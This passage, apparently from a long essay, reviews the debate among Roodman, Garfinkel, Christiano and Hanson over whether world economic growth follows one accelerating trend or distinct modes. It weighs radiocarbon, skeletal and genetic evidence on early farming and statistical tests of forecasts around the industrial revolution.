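Roodman tested whether errors in the early data could have distorted his estimate of B. He used HYDE's uncertainty ranges, which shrink from 100% in 10,000 BCE to 75% in the year 1, 25% in 1700 and 1% in 2000. HYDE's developers don't say how likely the true values are to fall within them. In one test, Roodman lowered every output figure according to its uncertainty, and in another he raised them all. In the upward test, he multiplied output by about 2.7 in 10,000 BCE, 2.1 in the year 1 and 1.3 in 1700.

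His estimate of B, originally 0.55, fell to 0.49 when he lowered the figures and rose to 0.62 when he raised them. The median year in which output becomes infinite moved from 2047 to 2050 with the lower figures and to 2043 with the higher ones. He also switched to De Long's output series, ending both series in 2000 to make them comparable, and B fell from 0.60 to 0.52. De Long's population figures come from the same sources, so the switch mainly tests the method of estimating income.

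These results seem to conflict with Christiano's, but Roodman's estimate also uses modern data. A rough calculation shows how much difference this makes. If growth depends on size through the exponent B, then for any two periods

B ≈ log(ratio of growth rates) / log(ratio of sizes)

The table applies this formula to Roodman's series, using the geometric mean of output at the start and end of each period as the size of the economy. The last column shows the results if output in the year 1 was twice the figure in the series.

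| Periods compared | B with output in the year 1 as given | B with output in the year 1 doubled |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE–1 CE and 1–1700 | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| 10,000 BCE–1 CE and 1950–2019 | 0.61 | 0.62 |

Doubling one number almost removes the acceleration before 1700, but it barely affects the comparison with the modern economy, where the differences are far larger than a factor of two. Since 1950, output has grown nearly a hundred times as fast as it did before the year 1, in an economy well over a thousand times as large.

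Roodman's test also raises all the early figures. After that change, output still grows about threefold between the year 1 and 1700. At that rate, it would have risen nearly 700-fold over the previous 10,000 years. In the adjusted series it rises about 39-fold, so the early acceleration remains. The test doesn't address Christiano's concern that the figure for the year 1 might be wrong while the figures on either side are roughly right.

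B stays stable in a comparison that spans the industrial revolution, so its stability can't show whether growth rose gradually or jumped. To find out what happened between the agricultural and industrial revolutions, researchers need evidence that nobody has already fitted to a growth curve, such as radiocarbon dates from ancient settlements.

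## Whether farming raised the growth rate

Archaeologists have dated enough charcoal, seeds and bone to track regional populations over thousands of years, including the centuries when people took up farming. The three readings of long-run growth predict different population curves for those centuries. If growth comes in modes, a region's population growth should switch from one steady rate to a much higher one. Hanson's doubling times of 224,000 years for hunting and about 900 years for farming correspond to growth of 0.0003% and 0.08% a year.

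If growth has followed one accelerating trend, the growth rate should have risen slowly, with no jump when farming arrived. World population grew about 40-fold between 10,000 BCE and the year 1 in the standard estimates, so with a B of 0.55 the growth rate should have risen nearly eightfold over that period. If growth before the industrial era had no lasting trend, the record should contain local surges that faded.

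### A higher limit or a higher growth rate

The largest population that a piece of land can support is its carrying capacity. Ecologists often describe how a population fills its land with the logistic equation:

dN/dt = r·N·(1 − N/K)

N is the population, K is the carrying capacity, and r is the rate at which the population grows when land is plentiful. The population grows at a rate close to r while N is far below K, and stops growing when N reaches K. A new way of getting food can raise K once, in which case the population surges and then levels off at a higher number. It can also permanently raise the growth rate.

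A one-time rise in carrying capacity and a start to permanent growth look alike for some centuries. Suppose 10,000 foragers fill a valley, and farming then raises its carrying capacity to 100,000, with an intrinsic growth rate (r) of 0.5% a year. In a neighbouring valley, also with 10,000 people, farming instead starts permanent growth of 0.4% a year.

| Years since farming began | Population with a higher limit | Population with permanently faster growth |
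|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 100 | 15,500 | 14,900 |
| 200 | 23,200 | 22,300 |
| 300 | 33,200 | 33,200 |
| 400 | 45,100 | 49,500 |
| 500 | 57,500 | 73,900 |
| 1,000 | 94,300 | 546,000 |
| 2,000 | 100,000 | 29.8 million |

The populations of the valleys differ by no more than 5% for the first three centuries. An archaeologist with evidence from only those centuries could not tell which valley had a limit.

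No real valley could hold 30 million farmers. Over thousands of years, a Malthusian population can grow only as fast as its carrying capacity does, and foragers can raise theirs too, with better traps or ways of storing food. Farming therefore raised the long-run growth rate only if farmers kept increasing the capacity of their land faster than foragers did, rather than increasing it a great deal once.

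World population totals can't show whether farming raised the growth rate, because farming reached different regions at different times. If it raised carrying capacity tenfold wherever it arrived and took 5,000 years to reach everyone, world population would grow by an average of 0.046% a year over those 5,000 years and then stop growing. That is close to the 0.037% a year in Kremer's figures for the ten thousand years before the year 1, yet no region's growth rate would have changed permanently.

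### How radiocarbon dates stand in for people

Living things take in carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon, until they die, after which the carbon-14 in them decays at a known rate. A laboratory can estimate the age of a seed, a bone or a piece of charcoal by measuring how much remains. The amount of carbon-14 in the air has varied, so researchers use a calibration curve to convert each measurement to a range of possible calendar dates, each with a probability. Adding up these ranges for thousands of samples gives a curve that should rise and fall with population, since more people leave more hearths and rubbish. The summed curve can show that a population doubled, but not how many people there were.

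Older material is more likely to have rotted or washed away, which makes populations seem to grow faster than they did. Under the usual correction, a sample from 13,000 years ago is about 42% as likely to survive as one from 6,000 years ago. Calibration also creates false peaks where the calibration curve is steep. A change in how people live can also alter how much datable material each person leaves. If farmers left twice as much as foragers, the number of dates would double without any growth in population. Spread over 7,000 years, that error would add 0.01 percentage points to the annual growth rate, but over 300 years it would add 0.23. Summed radiocarbon dates are therefore more reliable for average growth over long periods than for growth in the centuries around the arrival of farming.

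### Foragers who grew as fast as farmers

*Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record* (Zahid, Robinson and Kelly, 2015) is the most direct challenge to the idea that farming sped up growth. It sums 7,900 radiocarbon dates from Wyoming and Colorado, where people lived by foraging. Between 13,000 and 6,000 years ago, the population there grew by an average of 0.041% (±0.003) a year, enough to double in about 1,700 years. Without the paper's correction for lost material, the figure is 0.053%.

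The researchers then compared this rate with published ones. Populations in Australia, and in Europe among people who were farming or starting to, had grown at about the same rate. A study of the whole of North America had found growth of 0.05% ± 0.03% a year, with no clear change when farming began there. Zahid and colleagues concluded that something common to all humans, such as the global climate or human biology, set the long-term rate, and that farming did not raise it.

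This is a problem for Hanson's model, because these foragers grew about 130 times as fast as his hunting mode. Growth must have been slower at some earlier time, because if it had always been 0.04% a year, the billion people alive in 1800 would imply only a handful 50,000 years before, and there were certainly more than that. But if foragers were already growing this fast soon after the ice age, the growth rate may have risen with the warmer and steadier climate rather than with farming.

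The result doesn't fit the accelerating trend either. The population of Wyoming and Colorado grew about 18-fold over those 7,000 years. If growth depended on the region's own population, then with a B of 0.55 its growth rate should have risen almost fivefold, but a constant rate describes the long-term rise well. Kremer could answer that the relevant population is everyone who could exchange ideas, which may have been most of the continent. But the population of North America as a whole also seems to have grown at a steady rate, though its figure is much less certain.

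There are good reasons to be cautious about the match between foragers and farmers. Zahid and colleagues measured growth only over the period when it looked exponential. Their average leaves out the years from 6,000 to 3,000 years ago, when the curve for Wyoming and Colorado levelled off and then fell, perhaps because people moved away. The European trend covers 10,000 to 4,000 years ago, but farming reached the regions in that study about 6,700 years ago on average. More than half of the period came before farming, so the trend doesn't measure how fast farming populations grew. The researchers also checked their result against world population estimates, which gave 0.043%, but those estimates come from an earlier version of HYDE and are partly guesswork.

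Smaller changes in the growth rate would be hard to detect. The Wyoming and Colorado curve differed from its trend by a factor of more than 1.5 about a tenth of the time. If farming had doubled a region's growth from 0.04% to 0.08% a year, its population after a thousand years would have been only 49% larger than without the change. The difference would become very large over ten thousand years, but in the first thousand it could be mistaken for an ordinary fluctuation. The data can rule out a jump as large as Hanson's 250-fold one much more easily.

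### Boom and collapse in early farming Europe

Averages over thousands of years can hide shorter booms and collapses. Shennan, Downey and colleagues studied twelve regions separately in *Regional population collapse followed initial agriculture booms in mid-Holocene Europe* (2013), using 7,944 radiocarbon dates. They first fitted steady exponential growth to 13,658 dates from across western Europe. They then simulated sets of dates from that trend, including the errors that calibration and small samples cause, and checked whether each region's curve strayed further from the trend than the simulated ones did.

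In ten of the twelve regions, population rose significantly above the trend after farming arrived and later fell back. Central and northern Germany were the exceptions. The table gives the dates for the ten.

| Region | Farming began (years ago) | First significant boom (years ago) | Length of boom (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rhône–Languedoc | 7,700 | 6,770–5,750 | 1,020 |
| Rhineland–Hesse | 7,400 | 7,410–6,500 | 910 |
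| Southern Germany | 7,400 | 7,150–6,900 | 250 |
| Paris Basin | 7,200 | 7,160–6,190 | 970 |
| Scotland | 6,000 | 5,920–5,470 | 450 |
| Danish Islands | 6,000 | 5,910–5,050 | 860 |
| Ireland | 6,000 | 5,730–5,480 | 250 |
| Scania (southern Sweden) | 6,000 | 5,730–5,430 | 300 |
| Jutland | 6,000 | 5,640–5,300 | 340 |
| Wessex and Sussex | 6,000 | 5,600–5,300 | 300 |

Most regions show signs of losing 30–60% of their people at certain points, a fall as severe as historians' estimates for the Black Death. Some people may have moved to neighbouring regions, but the populations of Ireland, Scotland and Wessex rose and fell at roughly the same time, so movement between them can't explain their losses. Shennan and colleagues found no link between the population changes and seven records of past climate, and suggested exhausted soil, disease or too much reliance on a few crops as possible causes.

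A rise in carrying capacity would explain the booms better than a permanent rise in the growth rate, which wouldn't by itself explain why they ended. In the valley example the population stays at its new limit, but the real populations collapsed, which implies that the first farmers grew too numerous for their land to sustain, or that the land got worse.

Archaeologists might have dated more samples from the first farmers simply because they find them interesting, which would create a false boom. Shennan and colleagues reply that most regions have several booms, including ones long after farming began. Pollen records separately confirm that at least some of the later declines were real, since trees return when people abandon fields. *Population discontinuity in the Paris Basin* (2026) reports that forest grew back in the Paris Basin between 2900 and 2500 BCE. Regrowth had reached its peak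 in Scania by about 3100 BCE and on the Danish island of Zealand between 3000 and 2800 BCE.

More recent work has mostly kept this picture but changed its details. *Explaining population booms and busts in Mid-Holocene Europe* (2023) describes a population that generally rose but went through repeated booms and busts into the Bronze Age. In *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* (2023), 5,263 dates from the central Mediterranean show population growth from about 8,100 years ago, a peak 7,500 years ago and then a thousand-year decline.

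*Multicentennial cycles in continental demography synchronous with solar activity and climate stability* (2024) links the swings to solar activity and the climate, which Shennan and colleagues had been unable to do. It also finds two booms separated by a standstill from 8,200 to 7,200 years ago, where coarser reconstructions had shown one long period of strong growth. How smooth early growth looks depends partly on how finely researchers divide time.

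*Tracing long-term demographic changes* (2019), however, reports a continuous population increase in central Europe and southern Scandinavia with no steep fall afterwards, and connects a later rise, around 3500 BCE, with the wheel, the wagon and better ploughing. Farming would have needed continued improvements of this kind to keep growth high after the first surge. Outside Europe, researchers still don't know whether a bust usually followed the adoption of farming or depended on local conditions. Roe and Hinz (2024), in *Estimating the prevalance of post-agricultural population declines through the global radiocarbon record*, combined a worldwide database of radiocarbon dates with one on past land use to estimate how common such declines were.

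### South America's two phases

South America is a useful comparison because people reached it late and few newcomers followed until historic times. *Post-invasion demography of prehistoric humans in South America* (Goldberg, Mychajliw and Hadly, 2016) collected 5,464 dates from 1,147 sites and compared several growth models. In the best-fitting model, population followed a logistic curve until 5,500 years ago, with an intrinsic growth rate of 0.131% a year, and had levelled off by about 9,000 years ago. It then grew exponentially by about 0.023% a year until 2,000 years ago.

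So whether farming raised the growth rate depends on which foragers the farmers are compared with. Farming populations grew faster than the foragers just before them, who weren't growing at all, but less than a fifth as fast as the first settlers, who had an empty continent to fill. The farmers' numbers also grew more slowly than those of the foragers of Wyoming and Colorado.

People in the north-west of the continent began domesticating plants about 9,000 years ago, but for more than three thousand years their crops only supplemented hunting and gathering. Growth did not resume until about the time people settled down and came to depend on farming.

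Goldberg and colleagues found that growth slowed as the population became denser in the first phase but not in the second, which is some of the better evidence for a lasting change in the rate. However, at 0.023% a year, a population only a little more than doubles in 3,500 years. If farming had raised the population the land could support to several times its earlier level, and the population was growing slowly toward that limit, growth would have slowed too little to detect by the time the data end.

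### What cemeteries reveal about births

Graves provide evidence that doesn't depend on how much rubbish people left. Where women have many children, the young make up a larger share of the living and so of the dead. The palaeodemographer Jean-Pierre Bocquet-Appel found that the share of young skeletons in European cemeteries rose when farming arrived, and inferred that women had begun to have more children. He estimated that births rose by about two per woman, and called the change the Neolithic demographic transition. Later research found the same rise in the share of young skeletons in other parts of the world.

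*The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe* (Downey, Bocaege and colleagues, 2014) reanalysed the cemetery data and found a significant correlation with summed radiocarbon dates from Europe. This correlation makes it less likely that the booms in the radiocarbon record appear only because farmers left more material behind.

But more births don't necessarily mean faster growth, because deaths may have risen too, and the skeletons don't show death rates. Zahid and colleagues calculated how closely births and deaths must have matched. At the survival rates of modern hunter-gatherers, women need to average 4.11 births for the population to grow by 0.04% a year, and 4.15 for it to grow twice as fast.

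An increase of two births would be far larger. Growth per year is roughly ln(R)/T, where R is the number of daughters per woman who survive to replace her and T is the length of a generation. Going from 4.11 to 6.11 births raises R by about half. With a generation of 25 years, growth would reach about 1.6% a year, and population would double about every 43 years. Over a thousand years, it would grow nearly ten million times larger. Deaths must therefore have risen to almost match births, probably within a few centuries. Higher fertility fits a temporary boom very well, but it can't show whether growth was faster after the boom.

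### What DNA adds

Geneticists estimate past population sizes from the differences between living people's DNA. Many use mitochondrial DNA, which children inherit only from their mothers. Mutations build up over time, so the differences between two people's sequences indicate roughly how long ago they shared a female ancestor. In a small population, she lived relatively few generations ago. If many lines of descent split at about the same date, the population was probably growing then.

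Gignoux, Henn and Mountain (2011) separated maternal lines typical of farmers from those typical of foragers and found expansions in Europe, south-east Asia and sub-Saharan Africa within the past 10,000 years. They concluded that farming populations had grown about five times as fast as foraging populations had in earlier expansions. In western Africa they found growth starting about 38,000 years ago and again about 4,600 years ago, close to when farming began there. Their sample of southern African foragers showed no growth in the past 20,000 years. Hawks (2011), in *Growing genetic data suggest a two-phase model for prehistoric population expansions*, notes that they had only 425 genomes.

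Separating the lines makes recent changes easier to see, but if farmers moved into a region and displaced the foragers, the farmers' lines would multiply even if the total population stayed the same. Fu, Rudan and colleagues (2012) sorted 1,151 European genomes in a similar way in *Complete Mitochondrial Genomes Reveal Neolithic Expansion into Europe*, so their results have the same problem. Hawks adds that many ancestors of today's Europeans lived in western Asia 10,000 years ago, so today's Europeans partly reflect the population there. Modern Europeans' DNA is a poor guide to how many people lived in Europe at that time.

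Other genetic studies place the main population expansions before farming. *Major Population Expansion of East Asians Began before Neolithic Time* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2011) reached this conclusion for East Asia using genomes from random samples of people instead of selected lineages. *Autosomal Resequence Data Reveal Late Stone Age Signals of Population Expansion* (Cox, Morales and colleagues, 2009) examined at least 20 stretches of DNA that people inherit from both parents, in about 184 people from seven populations. It found signs of population growth in the Late Stone Age among African foragers as well as farmers.

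A larger expansion isn't always a faster one, though. Discover's *Most mtDNA lineages expanded before the Neolithic?* quotes a later study by Zheng's group, in which African populations grew fivefold between about 15,000 and 11,000 years ago and twofold between about 5,000 and 4,000 years ago. These figures work out at 0.04% a year for the earlier expansion and 0.07% for the later one. The dates are too rough to put much weight on the difference, and the Discover article questions whether they are right at all.

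Miller, Manica and Amos (2018), in *Global demographic history of human populations inferred from whole mitochondrial genomes*, ran what should have been a stronger test, using more than 1,700 genomes from twenty populations and ancient DNA to set the mutation rate. They found no change in population size that matched the arrival of farming in any of the four regions they studied. Since they regard the archaeological evidence for population growth with farming as plentiful, their result is better evidence that the method is weak than that farming had no effect. The older changes they did find might reflect growth, or only changes in how groups mixed.

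One problem is that these methods estimate effective population size, which depends on how many people left descendants and how they mixed, and can be far smaller than the number of people alive. In the discussion of *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, one participant gives the example of a tribe with better technology that wipes out a distant one and takes its land. The total population may then rise while the effective size falls, because much of the genetic diversity has been lost. Garfinkel had hoped that the two would at least grow at similar rates, but he accepted that the genetic data probably can't show trends in total population.

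### Separate accelerations or spliced curves

That leaves the radiocarbon record as the main evidence, and Garfinkel and Christiano interpret it differently. Garfinkel worked from published graphs for several regions and didn't run his own statistical tests. Most showed a large, short burst of population growth, which the researchers often attributed to the start of intensive farming, and in many, population then stayed flat or fell. Over the few thousand years around each burst, average growth was about as fast as in the standard estimates for the years 1 to 1500. If both sets of figures are right, growth did not speed up much between the two revolutions.

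Roodman called this his favourite part of Garfinkel's essay. He thought it suggested that farming had accelerated growth separately in each region, as industry later did.

Christiano objects that two joined exponential curves will appear to fit almost any noisy series well, because one can choose where to join them. He tried this on random growth models without a break, and their output looked much like the regional graphs. He also noticed that the supposed turning point was a different event in each region. People there had usually been farming for some time already, and the only reason to date the start of intensive farming to that point was that population then began to rise. If researchers date intensive farming by the growth it is meant to explain, the match in timing is not evidence that farming raised the growth rate.

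Garfinkel concedes that he doesn't know how the researchers chose their dates, and that there would be reason for suspicion if they chose them after seeing the data. He thinks there is about a one in three chance that the radiocarbon data are useless for deciding between the two views. Christiano trusts the data less, particularly for periods when people were changing how they lived and what they made.

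His objection is weaker where other evidence, such as the oldest cultivated seeds, dates the start of farming. *A Bayesian approach for fitting and comparing demographic growth models* (2021) uses the radiocarbon dates themselves to estimate when population growth changed. On the Japanese island of Kyushu, the growth rate rose considerably about a hundred years after the earliest evidence of rice farming. The data cover too short a period to show whether the faster growth lasted.

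The European regions provide a weaker version of this test. Their booms started anywhere from immediately to more than 900 years after farming arrived, which leaves a lot of room for coincidence, and six of the ten regions adopted farming at about the same time, so they aren't ten independent trials. Still, booms followed farming often enough that pure chance is an unlikely explanation. It is much harder to find a region where the faster growth clearly continued, as it must to count as a growth mode.

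World population totals before 1700 do little to show whether farming raised the growth rate. When Garfinkel gave longer intervals more weight, he found that growth rose significantly with population for most of the period, but this result depended mainly on the interval from 10,000 to 5000 BCE, when farming began. Without that interval, the relationship was not clear until about the industrial revolution.

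## Whether the industrial revolution is surprising given earlier growth

Estimates of world output are better after 1700 than before it, so researchers can ask how unlikely growth after 1700 was, given how the economy had grown until then. This is a narrower question than they can ask about the agricultural revolution. Roodman answered it using his own model, in which growth follows a single accelerating trend, and the result is evidence against that model.

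### Why a close fit proves little

Roodman's complaint about undescribed errors applies to any chart on which a curve runs close to the data. In the discussion of *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, he gives the example of an S-curve fitted to world population that levels off around 1950. Population kept climbing, so every later figure lies above the curve. The average error may still be small overall, but the errors after 1950 all have the same sign. Statisticians call this resemblance between neighbouring errors serial correlation. If errors were independent and equally likely to fall on either side of the curve, the probability of seven in a row above it would be 1 in 128.

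Comparing average growth before and after a chosen date can also mislead. Suppose output follows a perfectly smooth hyperbola with a B of 0.55 that reaches infinity in 2047. There are no shocks, and the rule never changes. Growth in any year is then 1/(0.55 × the years left until 2047), which gives these averages:

| Century | Average growth per year |
|---|---|
| 1300–1400 | 0.26% |
| 1400–1500 | 0.31% |
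| 1500–1600 | 0.37% |
| 1600–1700 | 0.46% |
| 1700–1800 | 0.62% |
| 1800–1900 | 0.94% |
| 1900–2000 | 2.07% |

Growth in this record averages 0.35% before 1700 and 1.21% after. If the seven century rates had come in random order, the probability that the three highest would fall in the last three centuries is 1 in 35. With half-centuries, the equivalent probability is 1 in 3,003. These low probabilities don't show that growth broke from its trend in 1700, since a split at 1600 gives the same two figures. They rule out constant growth, which nobody in this debate defends. A useful test has to compare actual growth with what an accelerating trend, including its usual shocks, would have produced.

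### Roodman's forecast for 1820

Roodman first fitted his equation to the 24 estimates of world output from 10,000 BCE to 1700. This gave him the best values for its four parameters and a measure of how uncertain each one was. He then simulated thousands of paths forward from 1700, when output was $397 billion. Each path had its own random shocks and slightly different parameter values, drawn from the range the early data allowed. He then checked where the actual output of 1820, $741 billion, fell among the simulated outputs for that year.

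It fell at the 95th percentile, so only about one path in twenty ended higher. In the discussion of Garfinkel's essay, Roodman describes the same result as a p-value of about 0.1, presumably because he also counts equally extreme outcomes on the low side. On its own this is weak evidence against the model, because researchers usually want a p-value below 0.05 before they reject a model, and even at that threshold they would reject one correct model in twenty.

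Roodman repeated the exercise for other dates, each time using the data up to the previous observation. The forecast for 1870 therefore reflected the fast growth before 1820, and the forecast for 1913 reflected growth up to 1870. Actual output was above the 90th percentile of the forecast both times. Output was low relative to the forecasts for all four of the most recent dates, from 1990 to 2019. The results start in 1600 because the fitting procedure often failed to converge with much less data, so this test can't show whether the growth of early farming populations was surprising.

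If the model is right and shocks are independent, each value has a 10% chance of landing above the 90th percentile. The chance that the values at three dates chosen in advance would all land there is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000. But Roodman had 14 dates, and the chance of at least one run of three among them is about 1 in 90. The fair figure lies between the two, because anyone asking about the industrial revolution would have looked first at the nineteenth century.

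Poor data could explain the first of the three high values, but probably not all three in a row. The usual uncertainty range for population in 1700 is 25% either way. If output in that year was 25% higher than Roodman's figure, growth from 1700 to 1820 was 49% instead of 87%. But if the estimate for 1820 was too high, growth would look too fast before that date and too slow after it, so a high value would tend to be followed by a low one rather than another high one.

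### When output outran the trend

The 95th percentile comes from a fit that excludes the industrial era. Roodman also fitted his equation to the whole record, and the table below uses the estimates from that fit. Each row starts from actual output and shows what the equation predicts would have followed without any shocks.

| Period | Output at the end without shocks ($ billion) | Actual output ($ billion) | Difference |
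|---|---|---|---|
| 1700–1820 | 690 | 741 | +7% |
| 1820–1870 | 1,005 | 1,128 | +12% |
| 1870–1913 | 1,570 | 2,767 | +76% |
| 1980–1990 | 29,500 | 27,133 | −8% |
| 1990–2000 | 43,300 | 36,806 | −15% |
| 2000–2010 | 64,900 | 53,704 | −17% |
| 2010–2019 | 102,000 | 73,640 | −28% |

Growth between 1700 and 1820 is unremarkable by this standard. It is surprising only if we have to estimate the acceleration from earlier figures. Growth from 1870 to 1913 departs greatly from the trend even with hindsight. Industry had spread well beyond Britain by then, so the clearest departure from the trend in world output came as industry spread rather than when it began. Roodman's percentiles from this fit likewise rise from 1820 to 1870 to 1913, and from 1960 onwards each is lower than the last.

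### Why output can still sit in the middle of the simulations

These results are compatible with Roodman's other finding, that world output mostly stays between the 40th and 60th percentiles of histories simulated from 10,000 BCE. Shocks have far longer to build up in those simulations, and after nearly 12,000 years the histories are very far apart. On Roodman's best estimates, output has already become infinite in half of them by 1527, so the 60th percentile for that year is infinite while the 40th is still finite. A band that wide can't show whether output in 1820 was unusually high for an economy that had produced $397 billion in 1700.

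The percentiles of successive observations are also closely correlated. An economy near the middle of the simulations in 1700 will almost certainly be near the middle in 1820, so the second observation adds little information. If the observations were independent and the model were correct, about a fifth would lie between the 40th and 60th percentiles, and finding most of them there would be evidence against the model.

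### Two checks on the percentiles

If a model is correct and each forecast starts from the previous observation, each new observation is equally likely to fall at any percentile of its forecast, from 0 to 100, and its percentile does not help to predict the next one. Roodman checked both properties using the model fitted to the whole record.

To check whether the percentiles were evenly spread, he used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the share of values below each level with the expected share. For example, 30% should fall below the 30th percentile. The p-value was 0.489, so a correct model would produce percentiles at least this uneven about half the time. But this test ignores order, so the values 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 count as evenly spread even if they climb steadily over time. He therefore also tested for serial correlation, and the p-value was 0.007. High values came next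 to high ones, and low next to low, more often than would be likely if the shocks were independent.

Roodman suspects that his model passed the first check only because 35 observations are too few to reveal a problem. When he used yearly data after 1950, the model failed both checks. It failed the check for serial correlation on all four versions of his output series, with and without the yearly data and the estimates before 10,000 BCE.

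The model does much worse with income per person. Fitted to world income per person since 10,000 BCE, it gives a B of 1.70, and income reaches infinity by 6822 BCE in half of the simulated histories. The equation can't easily produce thousands of years of flat incomes followed by a sudden rise. Roodman did not expect it to work well here, because people reinvest output, not output per person, and his equation has no separate variable for population.

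Roodman concludes that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past, and that his model is too rigid to accommodate an event as large and sudden as the industrial revolution. In the discussion with Garfinkel, he accepts that growth may speed up in episodes. This concession is notable because he built the best statistical case for a single trend. It doesn't establish that Hanson or Garfinkel is right, though, because Roodman tested only his own model.

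### Luck that lasts

Christiano explains the run of high values differently. Roodman's equation treats shocks as independent, but Christiano thinks everyone should agree that a slow doubling of the economy is more likely to be followed by another slow one, and a fast doubling by another fast one. Suppose that after one value above the 90th percentile, the next has a 50% chance of being there too. The probability of three in a row from a given date is then 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 1 in 40, which is 25 times the 1 in 1,000 chance if the values were independent.

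Lasting luck would make the nineteenth century compatible with a long-run trend, but it would also make the two views harder to tell apart. If some favourable condition raised growth from 1700 to 1913, a supporter of growth modes could reasonably call those two centuries a mode. The two sides would then disagree only about whether growth tends to return to the old trend afterwards. The low values since 1990 don't settle this, because they could mean that either the luck or the trend ended.

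### What the figures before 1700 can rule out

How surprising 1820 looks depends on how much acceleration the earlier figures contain. Garfinkel started in 10,000 BCE and estimated B again each time he added a population figure. With the figures up to 1700, his estimate was about −0.2 to 0.5. The estimates were clearly below 1, but they were not clearly above zero until about 1750.

The range for 1700 is very wide. Population rose about 150-fold between 10,000 BCE and 1700. If B was 0.5, the growth rate rose twelvefold over that time, and if it was −0.2, the growth rate fell by almost two-thirds. Failing to rule out constant growth therefore doesn't show that growth was constant.

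Garfinkel also fitted two curves directly to the population figures, one exponential and the other a hyperbola with B set to 1. The exponential fitted better from 5000 BCE until a couple of centuries before the industrial revolution. When he included the estimate for 10,000 BCE, both fitted about equally badly.

Roodman objects that the second comparison tests the wrong claim. Kremer found a B near 1, but growth accelerates towards infinity for any B above zero, and Roodman's own estimate is 0.55. Evidence against a B of 1 therefore counts against only one speed of acceleration. Garfinkel accepts this, and says he began by testing for 1 and only partly rewrote the essay around the broader claim. He says he would be satisfied if accurate data from 5000 BCE to 1700 gave an estimate of B that was not significantly below 0.5. The top of his range for the data up to 1700 is almost exactly 0.5,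 so the existing figures are borderline by his own standard. He adds that he assumed the errors followed an ordinary bell curve, and that Roodman's treatment of shocks might have given a different answer.

If the usual population estimate for the year 1 is too low, as Christiano thinks it may be, growth accelerated less before 1700 than Roodman's data imply. A model fitted to corrected figures would probably have forecast lower output for 1820, so the actual figure would look more surprising.

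### Comparing the rival curves

Hanson reports average errors of 1.8% for his sum of four exponentials, 1.7% for the CES version and 10% for the best hyperbola, which becomes infinite in 2004.

He calls these average percentage errors, but they probably aren't the typical gaps between the curve and the data. The population estimates behind his series don't change between 200 and 500 CE, while his farming term grows by 27%, so the curve must miss at least one of those dates by more than 10%. The figures make more sense as averages of the squared errors in the logarithm of output, which his method minimises. In that case, the typical gaps are larger, at about 13% for the exponentials and 32% for the hyperbola, but the exponentials still fit much better.

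These errors also allow a rough check of Christiano's objection that growth modes have too many parameters. The sum of exponentials has eight, and a simple hyperbola has two or three. A common way to adjust for this is the Bayesian information criterion, which starts with the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the data and subtracts half the logarithm of the number of observations for each parameter. With 54 observations, that is about 2 points per parameter, so the extra parameters lower the exponentials' score by 10 to 12 points relative to the hyperbola's, while their closer fit raises it by at least 46. The penalty is far too small to reverse the result, although the calculation assumes independent errors, and Hanson's errors come in swings that last for centuries.

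A better defence of the accelerating trend is that Hanson compared his modes with a single smooth hyperbola, which doesn't allow for lasting shocks. If a hyperbolic economy has a B of 0.55 and would reach infinite output in 12,000 years, losing 10% of output at the start delays that date by about 700 years. Output would then move far from the original curve even though the growth rule never changed. Roodman's model predicts departures of this kind. Hanson's result is therefore good evidence against a hyperbola without shocks, but not against an accelerating trend with them.

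### Which idea deserves the benefit of the doubt

Christiano also sees no reason to think, before looking at the data, that two sudden jumps are more likely than a continuous but noisy rise. He suspects that people take the jumps seriously only because histories traditionally describe two revolutions. He argues that Garfinkel can't reject the early population figures as guesswork and then rely on a traditional story that rests on similar guesswork. Garfinkel answers that economic historians draw on much more than estimates of total output, though he admits that their evidence is far from great and that they disagree about a lot.

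Another participant finds the argument from parameters only mildly persuasive, because knowledge of similar systems could easily outweigh it. He thinks most industries grow quickly, level off and often decline. If a few of these surges are far larger than the rest, they will account for most economic growth, and the economy as a whole will seem to grow in jumps. Christiano thinks industries with one quick surge are the exception, since productivity in semiconductors, farming, batteries and manufacturing has risen fairly continuously for decades or longer. A third participant supports Christiano with published charts of falling costs, in which very few of the trends seem to level off, but the participant who argued for surges thinks many do. Even if progress within each industry is smooth, the whole economy could still jump when a new kind of industry takes over.

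### Forecasting data the model hasn't seen

Comparing the models' forecasts could avoid some of these arguments. One could fit each model to the data up to a given date, record the probability it gives to the growth that actually occurred over the next century, and repeat this century by century. Multiplying the probabilities gives each model a score. Extra parameters don't automatically raise the score, because a model fitted too closely to chance variation in past data will tend to forecast badly.

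A model can do well in this contest even if it predicts one century badly. Suppose one model gives a probability of 0.5 to what happened in each of nine ordinary centuries and 0.05 to what happened in the tenth, the most dramatic. A second model gives 0.4 to each ordinary century and 0.2 to the tenth. The first model's score is almost twice as high, even though it gave the tenth century's outcome only a quarter of the probability that the second did. Christiano expects Roodman's equation to beat Hanson's modes in such a contest, even though the equation's errors are correlated. Roodman's rolling forecasts are half of the work needed to run it. The other half is adding a description of errors to Hanson's modes, which lack one.

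### Years or doublings

Part of the disagreement is over how much each period of history should count. If growth is equally likely to speed up in any year, every year without acceleration is equally good evidence against a trend. But if the wait for the next acceleration depends on how fast the economy is growing, periods should be measured in doublings of the economy instead. The table divides Roodman's series by years and by doublings.

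| Period | Share of the years | Doublings of output | Share of the doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE–1 CE | 83% | 5.6 | 39% |
| 1–1500 | 13% | 1.8 | 12% |
| 1500–2000 | 4% | 7.1 | 49% |

Christiano prefers to measure history in doublings of output. He treats the five centuries after 1500 as about as important as the whole period from 10,000 BCE to 1500, and growth did accelerate for most of those five centuries. He estimates that changes within the earlier period provide only a third of the evidence that can distinguish continuous acceleration from a series of exponentials. The years from 1 to 1500 matter least because output doubled less than twice. A B of 0.55 implies that the growth rate should only have doubled in that time, and data this poor could easily hide such a change.

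Christiano would therefore replace Garfinkel's regression with a simpler check, looking a few doublings ahead from each point in history to see whether growth had sped up. Garfinkel replies that if the data were accurate, a regression that allows for both constant and accelerating growth would be better, because one unusually fast millennium could be chance. Their aims also differ. Christiano wants to know how long to wait for the next acceleration, while Garfinkel wants to test Kremer's explanation of the industrial revolution, for which the period before the revolution matters most.

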